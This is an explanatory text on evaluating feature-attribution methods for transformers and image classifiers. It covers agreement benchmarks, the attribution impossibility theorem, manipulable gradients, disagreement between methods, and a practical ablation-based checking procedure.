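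Planted words have the advantage that researchers can add one to a sentence and check that the prediction changes. But a single decisive word is much easier to find than the scattered evidence in ordinary text.

In natural sentences, grammar can indicate which word an attribution should highlight. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* used about 29,000 sentences in which the model must choose between a singular and a plural verb. The quantity to be attributed was the logit of the form the model chose minus that of the other form, and the verb's subject was expected to score highly. The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scored tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose correctly. Each cell gives the result for a smaller and a larger model.

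| Method | BERT base / large | GPT-2 small / XL | Llama-3.2 1B / 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.867 / 0.885 | 0.690 / 0.614 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.688 / 0.560 | 0.738 / 0.823 | 0.690 / 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 / 0.641 | 0.705 / 0.779 | 0.884 / 0.885 |
| Gradient norm | 0.775 / 0.555 | 0.592 / 0.579 | 0.283 / 0.275 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 / 0.212 | 0.262 / 0.321 | 0.365 / 0.377 |
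| Random | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.241 |

ALTI-Logit splits the logit among the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, then traces the attention part back to the tokens, holding the attention weights constant. It was the best method on GPT-2, while AttnLRP was clearly best on Llama. The gradient norm tied with AttnLRP on BERT base, which fits Bastings and colleagues' result, but it barely beat chance on Llama. The researchers could not explain why the results differed so much between model families with mostly similar components. A method's success on BERT is therefore weak evidence that it will work on a current language model.

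The ranking also depends on the measure. LRP beat ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 small when the measure was the share of positive scores that fell on the subject (0.367 against 0.342). Another measure required every word except the subject to have a zero or negative score. Every method except gradient × input did worse than random scores on this measure, and the researchers concluded that the requirement was unreasonable.

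The requirement is unreasonable partly because other words can help too. In "The two old keys to the cabinet are", the word "two" shows that the verb should be plural, so a faithful attribution might credit it. The same doubt arises for patterns planted in graphs.

Doubt about whether an attribution is right can make a result on medical images impossible to interpret. Cedro and Chlebus trained classifiers to detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and several reached an AUROC of 0.86 or 0.87. They then selected as many top-scored pixels as doctors had marked. Across all models and methods, between 0.9% and 3.3% of the selected pixels lay inside the marked area. The marked areas covered 1.4% of the image on average, so the maps were close to random. Either the attributions missed what the classifiers used, or the classifiers used something outside the marked area. Covering the marked area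 and running the classifiers again would help show which.

### The impossibility theorem

Some failures don't depend on the test. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how a model responds when one feature changes slightly, for instance whether a higher credit score would raise the chance of a loan. They prove that some attributions can do no better than guessing at this, under three conditions:

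- The method is complete (its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. Linear means that if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on the order-averaging rule from economics, satisfy both.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of small changes that the user is asking about.
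- The possible models are flexible enough that their behaviour inside this range doesn't determine their behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user has a rule for deciding from the score whether the output would rise or fall. "No better than guessing" here means that the rule's worst-case accuracy on models whose output rises and its worst-case accuracy on models whose output falls add up to at most 100%, which is the total a coin toss achieves.

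One feature is enough to show why. Bilodeau and colleagues use models of the form axⁿ − x. With a = 1 and n = 2 this gives

f(x) = x² − x

At x = 1 the slope is 2 − 1 = 1, so raising x slightly raises the output. Since there is only one feature, completeness fixes its score at f(1) minus the baseline output:

| Baseline | Baseline output | Score |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

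Depending on the baseline, the feature appears to lower the output, have no effect or raise it. The opposite model, g(x) = x − x², also gets a score of 0 with a baseline of 0, but raising x from 1 lowers its output. Someone who sees only this score cannot tell the two models apart.

Each of these scores is exactly the difference in output between x = 1 and the baseline, so none is miscalculated. They don't measure how the output responds near x = 1, which the plain gradient describes correctly for small enough changes. The theorem doesn't apply to the gradient because it isn't complete and has no baseline.

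The theorem concerns the worst case, so trained networks could still behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested small networks on five tabular datasets and convolutional networks on three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The experiments did not include transformers, and they changed single pixels, which may matter little to an image classifier.

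Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task exactly and then querying the model directly. To find out whether a classifier responds to a watermark, one can change the watermark many times and record the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect an effect of a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time without false alarms, as long as the model's output can't change too abruptly. This figure covers the worst case, so an ordinary model would probably need far fewer runs.

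Arora and colleagues offer Matryoshka attribution as an answer to the theorem. It avoids the theorem's conditions because its scores need not sum to any particular total and it directly optimises a loss that the user chooses. The result is only as good as that loss, however, as the trouble with CPR shows.

### Gradients unrelated to the prediction

A gradient can be exact and still have nothing to do with how a classifier tells classes apart. Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax depends only on differences between logits. Consider a classifier with two classes:

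z₁ = 2x₁

z₂ = 0

Suppose a classifier has two logits, z₁ and z₂, and neither depends on the input x₂. Adding 100x₂ to both leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the gradient of z₁ with respect to x₂ from 0 to 100. A heat map of that gradient would then highlight x₂, even though x₂ doesn't affect the choice between the classes. Standard training doesn't penalise such a shared term, because its loss depends only on the probabilities. A sensible-looking map of a single logit is therefore poor evidence of what the classifier relies on.

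A contrastive target removes the shared term, but it doesn't protect against deliberate deception. *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (Junlin Wang, Tuyls and colleagues, 2020) shows that text models can be altered so that their predictions barely change but their gradients highlight irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of". Sarpong and Commey cite similar results for other kinds of attribution. This works because a tiny ripple in a function can have a steep slope, as in the example from DAVE. An outside auditor should not trust a developer's heat maps without other evidence. Removing words and rerunning the model should reveal the mismatch, since the predictions still depend on the words that matter.

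### Why methods disagree

Different methods often rank the same inputs differently. Krishna and colleagues (2022) compared six attribution methods on four tasks and, as Sarpong and Commey report, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because the methods answer different questions, as in the investment example. Sarpong and Commey trace most disagreements to five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the region over which a method perturbs the input, and the rule for passing scores back through the network. They argue that every attribution depends on such assumptions, so researchers should publish them with their heat maps.

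Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are accurate, because some methods, such as ε-LRP and gradient × input in ReLU networks, are the same calculation. Two methods that share a baseline may also share its faults.

The same attribution method can rank features differently for two equally accurate models. Suppose a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches. One trained model may rely on the first column and another on the second. A ranking that stays the same for both must be unfaithful to at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the scores have a particular sum, so one way to avoid the conflict is to leave such features tied. Words in a text are often redundant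 in the same way, so a ranking from one trained model is weak evidence of what another would use.

### Finding unknown flaws

Many people use attributions to look for flaws in a model, such as a classifier's reliance on a hospital's label instead of the patient's lungs. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to depend on planted artefacts and examined whether explanations would reveal this to someone who didn't know what to look for. The methods they tested were ineffective, especially for artefacts like a blurred background, which isn't a visible object. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the classifier didn't use.

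Interpreting a heat map is harder than scoring the planted-word tests, in which the researcher knows which word should rank first. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output, but not which property of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the background, a viewer might suspect the grass, the colour or the lighting before thinking of blur.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) asked people to use attribution maps to predict what image classifiers would do. How much the maps helped varied widely depending on whether the task was detecting a bias, learning an unfamiliar classification strategy or understanding a model's mistakes. For text, Yin and Neubig's contrastive explanations helped people only slightly.

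Learned features can make a flaw easier to recognise because they show what the model responded to, as in Marks and colleagues' work on gender bias. But the researchers had planted that bias themselves, so their result doesn't show that people would find a bias they did not expect.

### A checking procedure

Suppose a company wants to know whether a model that sorts customers' complaints into categories relies on their postcodes. A reasonable check has four steps:

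1. **State the causal question.** "Is the postcode important?" is too vague. "Would the model choose another category if the customer had a different postcode?" specifies both the change and the outcome.
2. **Fix the target and the baseline before looking at any map.** Here the target could be the logit of the chosen category minus that of the runner-up, and the baseline another real postcode. Choosing them afterwards makes it easy to pick the most convincing picture.
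3. **Compare the scores with ablation on a random sample.** For 200 complaints, replace the postcode, rerun the model and compare the measured change in the target with the change that the attribution predicted. Do the same for some low-scored and randomly chosen words, since testing only the top words can't reveal what the method missed. Replace some words in groups too, in case they can stand in for one another.
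4. **Report the variation.** Repeat the comparison with several postcodes and a second kind of replacement, and with a retrained copy of the model if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond this one. Publish the range of results, including the complaints for which the attribution was wrong.

With five replacement postcodes, the postcode test takes 1,000 runs in addition to the 200 originals. If the company cares only about postcodes, it can get its answer from those runs without gradients. Attribution becomes useful when there are thousands of words or components, because it can produce a shortlist to test by ablation.
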